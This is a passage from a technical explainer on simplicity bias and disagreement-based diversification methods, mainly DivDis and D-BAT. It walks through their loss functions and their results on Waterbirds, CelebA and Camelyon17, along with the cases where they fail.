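A new seed may also lead back to the same rule, because standard training tends to find simple rules, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. To see how strong it can be, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images with a handwritten digit above a small photograph. In one class the digit was always 0 and the photograph showed a car, while in the other the digit was always 1 and the photograph showed a truck. A network could get 95.4% right using the photographs alone. But all four kinds of network trained on the combined images relied entirely on the digit. Shuffling the digits between images made their answers random, while shuffling the photographs had no effect.

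The bias persisted even when the simple feature was less reliable. On artificial data, networks used a simple feature that allowed only 95% accuracy and ignored several complex features that each allowed 100%. Ordinary ensembles did not solve the problem, because their members all relied on the simplest feature. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, if nearly every training run learns to classify animals by the ground, the difficulty of a photo of a cow on sand is close to 1.

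Whether more data helps depends on how well the shortcut works in the training data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as if it chose the rule that needs the fewest bits in total. Each rule needs a fixed number of bits to describe it, plus more for every example it predicts imperfectly. Suppose the ground rule needs 100 bits plus 0.3 per photograph, and the animal rule needs 1,000 bits plus 0.1 per photograph. The ground rule then needs fewer bits up to 4,500 photographs, and the animal rule needs fewer after that. But if every cow stands on grass, both rules predict perfectly and need no bits per photograph, so the ground rule needs fewer bits however many such photographs there are. In experiments with coloured digits, the features that networks relied on changed with the amount of data much as this theory predicts.

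Simplicity bias can also help when the right rule is the easier one to learn. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two optimisers, procedures for adjusting a network's parameters, on handwritten digits with a misleading pixel. Stochastic gradient descent, which has the stronger simplicity bias, did better when the pixel was faint, while Muon, which learns the digit and the pixel at about the same time, did better when the pixel was bright.

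### Fitting the labels while disagreeing elsewhere

DivDis needs labelled *source data*, such as the photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, and *unlabelled target data* that also include other combinations of animal and background. The network has one shared body, which extracts features from an image, and several *heads*. Each head is a final layer that turns those features into an answer. Most of the experiments used two heads.

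In the first stage, training reduces the following loss:

sum over heads of fit(i) + λ₁ × sum over pairs of heads of I(i, j) + λ₂ × sum over heads of R(i).

The term fit(i) is the cross-entropy of head i on the labelled source data, so every head must learn to label those data correctly. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the other two terms, which use only the heads' predictions on the target data.

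I(i, j) is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. If p(a, b) is the share of target images for which head i answers a and head j answers b, and pᵢ(a) and pⱼ(b) are the shares for each head separately, then

I(i, j) = sum over all a and b of p(a, b) × ln[p(a, b) / (pᵢ(a) × pⱼ(b))].

This is zero if the two heads' answers are statistically independent across the target images, and positive otherwise.

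R(i) discourages a head from giving the same answer to every target image. It compares the head's answers with the share q(a) that the engineer expects for each answer:

R(i) = sum over all a of pᵢ(a) × ln[pᵢ(a) / q(a)].

If the engineer expects cows and camels to be about as common in the target data as in the source data, q can be their shares of the source labels.

Each head outputs probabilities rather than definite answers, so DivDis calculates p(a, b) by multiplying the two heads' probabilities for each image and averaging over a batch. With two possible answers, the penalty is therefore zero exactly when the covariance between the heads' outputs is zero. The Littlewood–Miller model also uses a covariance across inputs, but the covariance is between chances of failure. DivDis has to use the heads' outputs because failures can't be identified without labels.

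Lee and colleagues tracked two heads during training on a simple two-dimensional problem. Both heads first learned much the same rule, which fitted the labels. After about 100 steps, the penalty began to push them towards different rules that still fitted the labels. Each training step takes roughly twice as much time and memory as an ordinary one, because the network processes a batch of target images as well as a batch of source images.

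### The penalty on four kinds of photograph

Suppose the target data contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. The penalty for several pairs of heads is then:

| First head | Second head | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by the animal | Goes by the ground | 0 |
| Goes by the animal | Goes by the animal | ln 2, or about 0.693 |
| Goes by the animal | Always gives the opposite answer | ln 2, or about 0.693 |
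| "Cow" if either clue suggests a cow | "Cow" only if both clues do | 0.085 |
| Goes by the animal | "Cow" for every photograph | 0 |

With an animal head and a ground head, each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs on a quarter of the photographs, and each head answers "cow" half the time. Every term in the sum is therefore 0.25 × ln[0.25 / (0.5 × 0.5)] = 0. Two identical heads both answer "cow" on half the photographs and "camel" on the other half, so the sum is 2 × 0.5 × ln[0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5)] = ln 2.

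A head and its exact opposite get the same penalty as two identical heads, although they disagree on every photograph. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information partly because a head that reverses another's answers still relies on the same clue. A ground head and its opposite would never both be wrong, so they would make a perfect 1-out-of-2 system. But each would be right on only half the photographs, so they would be a poor pair if the engineer has to choose one.

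The fourth pair disagrees on half the photographs, just as the animal and ground heads do, but its two answers are not independent. Whenever the head that needs both clues answers "cow", the other head does too.

A head that always answers "cow" also has no mutual information with any other head, which is why the loss includes R. If the engineer expects half the answers to be "cow", this constant head has an R of ln 2, while the animal and ground heads each have an R of 0. All these values depend on the mix of target photographs. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that DivDis works best with a balanced mix like this one.

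### Choosing one head

The first stage may produce an animal head and a ground head, but nothing in the labelled source data or the unlabelled target data shows which one is right, so the second stage needs new information. In the main version, DivDis ranks the target images by how much the heads' predictions differ, and a person labels the top few. DivDis then keeps the head that classifies the most of these correctly. One labelled image of a cow on sand is enough to choose between the animal and ground heads.

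With two heads and two possible answers, exactly one head is right on each image they disagree about, so the head that is right on more of these images is more accurate overall. But the few images they disagree about most might not be typical of all their disagreements, so a small sample can still lead to the wrong choice.

An engineer could instead label random target images, which has the advantage that it can be done before training. But a random image helps to choose between the heads only if they disagree about it. In the example with four kinds of photograph, they disagree about half, so five random images have a 97% chance of including at least one they disagree about. If they disagreed about only 1% of images, the engineer would need to label about 300 for a 95% chance.

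Lee and colleagues also prove a general guarantee for random labels. To pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

2 × (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

labels, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. For two heads and 95% confidence, this comes to 36 labels if the error rates differ by 0.5, and 877 if they differ by 0.1. The size of the network makes no difference, because the labels only have to distinguish a few finished heads.

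The third option needs no target labels. A visualisation method called Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that most affect each head's answer, and a person can then choose the head whose answer depends on the animal. This works only if the person knows which clue is right and can recognise it in the highlighted region.

DivDis keeps only the chosen head, and combining the heads would defeat the purpose of the method. For a cow on sand, the animal head predicts "cow" and the ground head predicts "camel", so averaging them gives no decision. If such ties were broken at random, the pair would average 75% accuracy across the four kinds of photograph, while the animal head alone would reach 100%.

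Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, do average several models, but for a different problem. They adjust a trained model while it processes unlabelled images, so they have no labels for choosing among the results. Five runs of an existing adjustment method, with different random seeds, reached nearly the same value of the training objective, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Shamsi and colleagues keep several deliberately different adjusted versions and average their predictions, which raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points in their main tests.

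### Experiments where the shortcut always works

The clearest test of DivDis uses Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. According to *Mind the GAP* (2024), the training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Lee and colleagues removed the last two groups to create a *complete spurious correlation*, in which the background predicts the type of bird perfectly.

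For unlabelled target data, they used the benchmark's validation set. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) explains that this set has each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, as does the test set. The measure of success was *worst-group accuracy*, which is the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the model handles worst. The comparison included a method by Teney and colleagues that trains models to respond to different changes in the input. Every method had two heads or two models:

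| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Teney and colleagues' method | 33.4% |
| Ordinary ensemble, with DivDis's selection step | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, about as much as the results varied between runs. Selection can't help much if neither model has learned to rely on the bird. The large gain therefore came from training the heads to disagree, although the selection step was still needed to identify which head to use.

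The term R also helped on this task. Without it, worst-group accuracy was 77.5% and varied more between runs. On a similar task with photographs of celebrities, leaving R out made no clear difference.

Lee and colleagues then compared DivDis with two other ways of using a few labelled target images. One added the images to the training data, and the other used them to retrain the last layer of an ordinary network. DivDis did better with 4 labels than either alternative did with 128. It also had the advantage of the unlabelled images, but the result fits the idea that choosing between two already learned rules takes much less evidence than learning a new one.

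The celebrity photographs came from CelebA, which has labels for 40 attributes. Lee and colleagues used it to make four tasks, each with a different pair of attributes that always went together in training. DivDis had the best worst-group accuracy on three of them, by 7 to 26 percentage points. On the fourth, which was to recognise wavy hair after training in which it always went with high cheekbones, DivDis reached 67.1%. An ordinary network reached 71.9%, and Group DRO, a method that concentrates on the worst group in the training data, reached 83.7%.

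DivDis was more than 75% accurate on Shah and colleagues' images of digits and photographs, where the photograph was the right clue, while the other methods did no better than guessing. Labeling one image on which the heads strongly disagreed was enough to find the better head, whereas choosing images at random took up to 32 labels.

DivDis was less successful when there were more than two clues. In another experiment, each image was a grid of four small pictures, and in training any one of them was enough to predict the label. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis with two heads and with four, and tested how well the best head could use each picture on its own:

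| Picture | Two heads | Four heads | Highest accuracy expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Item of clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Small photograph | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so even with four heads, none learned much from the photograph, the hardest clue. If the photograph had been the right clue, no selection step could have found a good head.

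### Results on the original benchmarks

The original versions of Waterbirds and CelebA are less extreme, because some training images contradict the shortcut. *Just Train Twice* (2021) introduced JTT, a method that makes use of these images. It trains a network briefly, then trains a second network with more weight on the training examples that the first one got wrong. Those examples tend to include many of the images that contradict the shortcut.

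Methods like JTT have settings that engineers must choose, and the results depend heavily on how they do so. They can pick the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires knowing the group of each validation image, or those with the best average accuracy, which does not. The worst-group accuracies on the test data were:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
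|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

On Waterbirds, DivDis was nearly as good as JTT when both were tuned with group labels, and much better when neither was. Lee and colleagues also found that settings that worked well on held-back source data tended to work well on the worst target group. An engineer might therefore tune DivDis without target labels, although choosing a head would still require some.

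The CelebA result is weak. The task was to recognise blond hair, and an ordinary network did worst on blond men, with an accuracy of 47.2% when tuned on worst-group accuracy. DivDis was only about 8 percentage points better than this and 26 points worse than JTT. When both were tuned on average accuracy, DivDis beat JTT, mainly because JTT did so badly.

Lee and colleagues designed DivDis for underspecified data, and they note that its heads will not learn different rules if only one rule fits the training data well. CelebA's training set has 1,387 blond men, who are exceptions to the rule that men are not blond. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Waterbirds also has 240 training images that contradict its shortcut. Another possible reason is that blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA's validation images. If the validation images served as the unlabelled data, the heads would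 have few images on which to disagree.

### Images from other hospitals

Camelyon17 is a more realistic test. A model must recognise tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied none of the labelled training images. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, so a rule that works in one may fail in another. Lee and colleagues used about 456,000 labelled images and 600,000 unlabelled ones. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for Noisy Student, the best of the five other methods they listed.

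The DivDis paper took its rivals' results from *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), but left out SwAV, for which that paper reports 91.4%. SwAV first trains a network to group similar unlabelled images together, then trains it on the labelled ones. The difference between SwAV and DivDis is smaller than the variation between runs, so the two did about equally well. The result shows that DivDis can work on a large data set, but not that disagreement is the best use of unlabelled images.

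Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a thin tube, so a model can learn to recognise the drain instead of the lung. Such a model would be least useful for patients who have not yet been treated. They measured how often a model gave a higher score to an X-ray with a collapsed lung than to one without. For patients without a drain, DivDis scored 73.7% and an ordinary network 71.7%. For patients with a drain, the figures were 90.2% and 90.4%.

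The gain is small, and DivDis remained much better at recognising the condition when a drain was visible. The researchers also chose the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which required knowing in advance what the shortcut was and which X-rays contained it.

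## D-BAT: training each model to disagree with the ones before it

*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) proposed D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), which trains whole networks one after another, whereas DivDis, from the same year, trains several heads side by side on one shared network. Each new network must fit the labelled data and contradict the earlier ones on unlabelled inputs of a different kind. The method comes from a bound on how often a model can be wrong on inputs whose correct labels are unknown.

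### Replacing an unknown error with a disagreement

A model h₁ that fits the training data has an error rate e(h₁) on the target data, and measuring it requires labels. Unlabeled target inputs are enough to measure d(h₁, h), the share of those inputs on which h₁ and another rule h give different answers.

The derivation assumes that some rule h* is optimal on both the training data and the target data. If h* is always right on the target data, h₁ is wrong exactly where it disagrees with h*, so

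e(h₁) = d(h₁, h*).

Nobody knows which rule h* is. But it fits the training data, so it cannot disagree with h₁ more than the most contrary rule that also fits them:

e(h₁) ≤ the greatest d(h₁, h) over all rules h that fit the training data.

Training a second model to fit the data and disagree with h₁ as much as possible approximates the right-hand side.

Suppose a model tells cows from camels by the ground, and the target photographs are split equally between cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Any rule that fits the training photographs agrees with this model about cows on grass and camels on sand. It can disagree only about the other half, so the bound on the model's error is 50%. A rule that uses the animal disagrees about that entire half, and if the animal is the right clue, the ground model is wrong half the time. If the ground were the right clue, the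 ground model's error would be zero, but the bound would still be 50% because it gives the worst case that the training labels allow.

### How much the shared rule assumes

A shared optimal rule cannot exist if the same input has different right answers in the two settings. Suppose a hospital lowers its threshold for calling a scan abnormal. Every rule that fits the old labels gives the old answer on scans between the two thresholds. Because these rules all agree on those scans, the bound there is zero, even though all their answers are now wrong.

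The rule must also be right on the target data, not just the best available. If h* makes mistakes, the true error of h₁ can exceed the bound by up to the error rate of h*.

A different problem arises if the set of possible rules is too large. Pagliardini and colleagues allow any labelling function. If no target input appears in the training data, a shared optimal rule then always exists, because one can combine the right answers for both sets into a single rule. But one can just as easily construct a rule that fits the training data and reverses h₁ on every target input, so the bound is 100%, which is uninformative. The bound becomes useful only if the search is limited to a smaller set of rules, such as those a network readily learns, and then the assumption that a shared optimal rule exists can fail.

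In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) explicitly limited the set and tested a closely related bound. They froze a trained network and let a second model, the *critic*, adjust only one final layer on top of it. They assumed that some critic would disagree with the network at least as much as the true labels do. Apart from sampling error, this is equivalent to assuming that the bound holds, so evidence for the assumption has to come from experiments.

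The tests used 11 collections of images. With critics that used the network's internal features, the true error never exceeded the bound, but the bound was off by 28 percentage points on average. With critics that used only the network's final outputs, the bound was off by 15 points and held in 99% of cases. The most accurate existing estimate was off by only 7 points, but it understated the error in 70% of cases. For networks trained to have similar internal features for the two kinds of data, the bound from final outputs held only 75% of the time, because such training leaves a critic fewer ways to disagree with the network.

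D-BAT itself gives no such guarantee. If training stops short of the greatest possible disagreement, the result underestimates the bound.

### The agreement loss

For a task with two possible answers, 0 and 1, let p₁(0) be the probability that the first model gives to answer 0, and so on. D-BAT penalises agreement on each unlabelled input by

−log(p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0)).

The sum in brackets is the chance that the two models would give different answers if each picked one at random according to its probabilities. With natural logarithms, a first model that gives "cow" a probability of 90% leads to these values:

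| Second model | Chance of different answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% "cow" | 0.18 | 1.715 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 90% "camel" | 0.82 | 0.198 |

If the first model gives each of the two classes a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.693 whatever the second model predicts, so the loss encourages disagreement on inputs where the first model is confident.

The second model minimises its ordinary loss on the labelled data plus α times this penalty. The labelled data don't directly constrain its answer for a cow on sand, so in principle even a small α can change that answer. For a cow on grass, the two terms conflict. Suppose the first model is certain of "cow" and such photographs are equally common in the labelled and unlabelled data. If the second model gives "cow" a probability of p, its loss on them is −log p − α log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 1/(1 + α). This is about 99% when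 α = 0.01, but only 50% when α = 1, which leaves the second model undecided about animals it has labels for.

Pagliardini and colleagues used values of α from 1 down to 0.000001. They needed smaller values for larger networks and for unlabelled data that resembled the training data. They warn that if the first model already does well on the unlabelled data, forcing the second to disagree strongly may cause it to make mistakes.

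D-BAT's penalty also differs from the mutual information that DivDis uses, which is as high for opposite models as for identical ones. If the unlabelled photographs show only cows on sand and camels on grass, an animal model and a ground model are opposites, so DivDis penalises them heavily, while D-BAT gives them the lowest possible penalty. Pagliardini and colleagues prefer their loss partly for this reason. They can also calculate it one input at a time rather than over a large batch.

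### Training in sequence

The bound treats the two models alike, and Pagliardini and colleagues first tried training them together but found this unstable. On a two-dimensional problem, it produced two moderately complicated rules and missed the simplest one. Training in sequence lets the first model learn the simplest rule, which may be the right one. Each later model is trained to disagree with all the earlier ones, and the penalty for agreeing is averaged over them.

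Like other methods that reward models for differing, D-BAT deliberately breaks the independent sampling assumption of the software models. It controls the difference more finely than a manager who forbids the second team to use the first team's algorithm, because the second model has to disagree with the first model's actual answers, not just use a different method. D-BAT still cannot target the first model's failures, because it has no labels to show where they are.

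Suppose the first model gets a yes-or-no input wrong in 30% of training runs. If the second model always contradicts it, the second is wrong in the other 70%, so the two are never wrong together. Independent models with the same error rates would both be wrong 21% of the time. The covariance of the two models' errors on this input is therefore −0.21, but the second model has become a poor classifier.

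### More than two classes

With three or more classes, a model can disagree with another in several ways. D-BAT takes the class that one of the two models predicts, treats all the others as "not that class", and applies the two-answer formula.

The loss can therefore fall without the models disagreeing. If the first model is certain of "cow" and the second gives 40% to "cow", 30% to "camel" and 30% to "horse", the loss is only 0.51, but both models answer "cow". Rosenfeld and Garg criticise the loss for this kind of weakness and propose a different one. Theirs produced somewhat more disagreement on average in their tests, although D-BAT's loss did very well on some data sets.

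Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, that with more than two classes, even perfectly minimising Rosenfeld and Garg's loss may not give the best combination of agreement on the training data and disagreement on the target data. They note that D-BAT's loss has no formal guarantee either. They recommend replacing Rosenfeld and Garg's loss with −log(1 − p₂(ŷ)), where ŷ is the first model's answer. D-BAT's loss reduces to this when the first model is certain and its answer defines the two groups, so their guarantee for the replacement also covers that special case, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any rule.

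### What the theorem proves

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, in one simplified setting, D-BAT makes the second model use a different feature from the first. Each input has two yes-or-no features, such as colour and shape, and in the training data both features always match the label. The first model uses only colour. The unlabelled data contain only the two combinations in which colour and shape conflict, in equal numbers. A second model that minimises the D-BAT objective then uses only shape.

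The proof is short because the training labels determine the answers for two of the four kinds of input, and disagreement determines the answers for the other two.

If a third feature also matches the label in training, the features can conflict on six kinds of input. By the same argument, the second model has to contradict colour on all six. It does this by answering "yes" to an input with the first colour only if both other features indicate yes, and to an input with the second colour if either of them does. This rule still depends on colour, so disagreement hasn't isolated the right feature. But if shape is the right clue and the six kinds are equally common, the rule is right on four of them, compared with two for the colour model.

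### Experiments with complete shortcuts

D-BAT could be used to find a better single model, to improve predictions by averaging the models, or to warn that an input is unfamiliar. Finding a better single model requires that one of the models has learned a good rule and that an engineer has some way to recognise it. Averaging requires models that are mostly right and make different mistakes. A warning only requires the models to agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones, even if they are all wrong about the unfamiliar ones.

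Pagliardini and colleagues tested the first use on three sets of images with a shortcut that always worked in training. In one, every handwritten digit had its own colour. In the others, a 0 or a 1 appeared above a picture of a coat or dress, or of a car or truck. At test time, the colour or the upper digit was random. They trained two models and reported the accuracy of the better one:

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
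|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit above clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit above vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

Ordinary training did little better than guessing. The last column shows the results when the unlabelled images contained other objects, such as frogs and cats in place of cars and trucks. These results show that D-BAT does not always need unlabelled data from the setting where people will use the model, but on the vehicles, the hardest task, most of the gain disappeared. For coloured digits, this version of the test was easier, with five digits instead of ten, and ordinary training reached 27.1%.

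The researchers picked the better model by its accuracy on labelled validation images in which the shortcut was also random. So D-BAT, like DivDis, needed some labelled data in which the shortcut did not predict the label to produce a single good model.

### One model or the average

On more natural data, the same experiments allow a comparison between choosing a model and averaging both. The figures are overall accuracy, so those for Waterbirds do not compare with the worst-group results for DivDis:

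| Data | Better ordinary model | Ordinary average | Better D-BAT model | D-BAT average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 80.9% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Camelyon17, unlabelled images from a different hospital | 80.3% | 80.9% | 88.8% | 85.9% |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 52.0% | 51.1% | 52.7% |

On Waterbirds and Camelyon17, choosing one model worked better than averaging them, as one would expect if one of the models had learned a worse rule. The large gain on Camelyon17 shrank but did not disappear when neither the labelled nor the unlabelled training images came from the test hospital.

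Office-Home has 65 kinds of everyday object. The models learned from product pictures and clip art and had to recognise ordinary photographs. Here averaging raised accuracy by 1.6 points with or without D-BAT. Training the models to disagree added only 0.7 points, not much more than the variation between runs. With artworks as the unlabelled data, the better D-BAT model was no more accurate than the better ordinary one, though the D-BAT average was 0.6 points better than the ordinary average. D-BAT may have helped less here because Office-Home has no single known shortcut for the models to avoid.

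### Disagreement as a warning

Averaging two contradictory models makes the ensemble indecisive, which is a drawback for classifying but can be useful as a warning. Pagliardini and colleagues tested whether D-BAT makes an ensemble less confident about unfamiliar images. They trained pairs of models to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with the digits 2 to 9 as the unlabelled data, and then showed them blends of a 0 and a 1, including some that exaggerated the differences beyond either digit. Ordinary pairs were uncertain only about blends near the boundary between the two digits. D-BAT pairs were also uncertain about blends far from it, although this varied a good deal from run to run.

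In a second test, ensembles of four models learned to sort small photographs into five classes, with photographs from five other classes as unlabelled data. They were then tested on images from a separate collection. Ordinary ensembles often assigned more than 90% probability to one answer, while D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 70%. On the five classes they had learned, D-BAT ensembles were only slightly less accurate, at 91.2% compared with 92% for ordinary ensembles.

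An engineer can also use trained disagreement to decide whether to keep trusting a deployed model. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces a test for this called the Detectron. It trains new classifiers to match the labels on the original training data while contradicting the deployed model on a small batch of new inputs. It then does the same with a batch of unseen inputs that resemble the training data. If the training data determine the answers, the classifiers are hard to train to disagree. Much more disagreement on the new batch suggests that several rules fit the training data and that the deployed model's answers on that batch depend on which one it happened to learn.

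With the threshold set to give false alarms 5% of the time, ten unlabelled tissue images from another hospital were enough for a correct alarm in 97% of trials, compared with 42% for the best rival method. A subtler change, to a newly collected set of everyday photographs, was detected in 37% of trials with ten images and 83% with fifty. Classifiers that train for too long also learn to disagree about familiar inputs, so their disagreement no longer distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) describes the same balance between missing unfamiliar inputs when models disagree too little and raising false alarms when they disagree too much.

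The Detectron needs the original training data and new training for each batch, which may be impractical with private medical records. D3M, the method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), avoids both. It learns a range of plausible final layers when the model is first trained. After deployment, it samples from that range and measures how far the most divergent sample departs from the model's usual answers. With ten images, it detected the change of hospital 89% of the time, but its threshold allowed 10% false alarms, compared with the Detectron's 5%. On a small heart disease data set, its results varied widely between runs.

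Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether D3M avoids raising an alarm when a change does no harm. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 and applied it to later ones. Its accuracy hardly fell, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures that included patients of other ages, its performance dropped and D3M did raise an alarm.

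It can also be hard in practice to find suitable unfamiliar data for the models to disagree on. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) avoids this problem by blurring an average of 30% of the training images and training the heads to disagree on those while labelling the clear ones correctly. For language models, *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* needs no special training, since it measures how improbable one model's answer is under a second model.

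An alarm based on disagreement between models can't catch a mistake that they all make. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) calls this "correlated agreement blindness" and tests whether changing one of the models reduces it. On one data set, replacing a model with one of another type lowered the correlation between errors from 0.61 to 0.52, and the system underrated slightly fewer cases. On a diabetes data set, the same kind of replacement raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.70, and the system underrated more cases.

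## When disagreement training fails and what has been tried instead

DivDis and D-BAT both penalise a pair of models based on how their answers compare on unlabelled inputs. A pair in which one model has learned exactly the right rule can therefore get a low penalty on one set of inputs and a high penalty on another. When the penalty is high, training tends to move the models away from the right rule.

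### The right pair on different sets of photographs

In the example of cows and camels, the right pair is an animal model and a ground model, which give different answers about cows on sand and camels on grass. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, call the share of unlabelled inputs on which two such rules conflict the *mix rate*. Suppose that each model gives its answer a probability of 90%, and that cows and camels, and grass and sand, are equally common. The penalties for this pair are then:

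| Mix rate | DivDis (mutual information) | D-BAT (agreement loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 0.22 | 0.20 |

D-BAT's loss is 1.715 on each photograph the models agree about and 0.198 on each one they disagree about, so the average loss falls steadily as the mix rate rises. DivDis's penalty is zero at a mix rate of 50%, where the two models' answers are independent, and positive at 100%, where their answers are opposites. If both models were fully confident, the penalty at 100% would reach its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.693.

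At a mix rate of 50%, D-BAT's penalty also pushes the second model to mislabel cows on grass. At 100%, a DivDis head can lower its penalty by calling half the cows on sand "camel" and half the camels on grass "cow". Its answers are then independent of the ground head's, but half of them are wrong.

Benoit and colleagues prove that much the same happens in a two-dimensional problem where each model can only separate the classes with a straight line. They fix the first model to the spurious feature and train a second one. At a mix rate of 100%, D-BAT finds the right line, while a sequential version of DivDis finds a line 45 degrees away from it. At 50%, DivDis finds the right line, and D-BAT's second model becomes the exact opposite of its first, so it gets every training example wrong. The proof assumes fully confident models, for which D-BAT's loss is infinite wherever they agree. Ordinary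 models behaved similarly in experiments.

On images of a digit above a car or truck, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from each method's best mix rate. Adjusting the weight of the penalty did not make up for this. The effect was much smaller on CelebA photographs, where the models had to learn hair colour from training data in which it always matched gender:

| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
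|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |

Moving from 50% to 100% changed either method's accuracy by less than 2 points. Having no photographs in conflict cost at least 10 points.

Daniels and colleagues later tested mix rates from 10% to 100% on six data sets, one of them text. DivDis again did best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. Daniels and colleagues also proved that the right pair gets DivDis's lowest possible penalty at only one mix rate, which depends on how common each answer is. If 20% of the photographs show cows and 20% show grass, that rate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. An engineer who collects unlabelled photographs has no reason to expect exactly this rate, and measuring it directly would require knowing both the animal and the ground in each photograph.

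### When the network does not readily learn the right rule

A suitable mix of photographs is not enough if the network tends to learn other rules. Benoit and colleagues trained several networks on the version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird. The pretrained ones had all learned from the same ImageNet photographs, but in different ways. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are different architectures, and MoCo-v2 and MAE are ways of pretraining without labels. The worst-group accuracies, with the better head reported for DivDis and the second model for D-BAT, were:

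| Network | Pretraining | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50 | With labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | With labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |

Without pretraining, neither method did better than 25%. With the labelled ViT-B/16, DivDis did worse than ordinary training. But on Office-Home, the collection of everyday objects, the same network gave both methods their best results, with 79.2% for D-BAT and 70.7% for DivDis, compared with 58.2% and 55.9% for the labelled ResNet-50. Accuracy on ImageNet didn't predict which network would work best either. The MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy but was well below the best on both of these tasks.

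DivDis's 70.5% is lower than the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported. The gap may be because Benoit and colleagues used a different build of the data set and switched off DivDis's usual random alterations to training images.

Without pretraining, the methods found rules that were wrong but easy for networks to learn. To measure how readily networks learn a rule, Benoit and colleagues trained two new networks on labels from that rule and checked how often they agreed on other images. In one Waterbirds experiment, the new networks agreed on 91% of images for the rules DivDis found, 84% for the true labels and 55% for random labels. DivDis's worst-group accuracy was 28.9% without pretraining and 81.3% when it started from a pretrained network.

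The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. In another experiment, the researchers divided ten kinds of photograph into two classes. They chose one wrong rule that simple fully connected networks readily learn and another that ResNet-18 networks readily learn, and used only training photographs on which both wrong rules matched the labels. They then built two sets of unlabelled photographs and trained D-BAT on each:

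| Unlabelled photographs | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Always contradict the fully connected network's rule, and ResNet-18's half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Always contradict ResNet-18's rule, and the fully connected network's half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT's first model learns whichever wrong rule its architecture favours. The second model did well only when the right answer always contradicted that rule, as the comparison of mix rates would suggest. A combination of network and data that works well for one task may not work for the next.

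### Whether more models help

Pagliardini and colleagues say D-BAT is meant to spread the models across all the rules that fit the training data, so that one model ends up close to the right rule. If two models miss it, the obvious remedy is to train more models.

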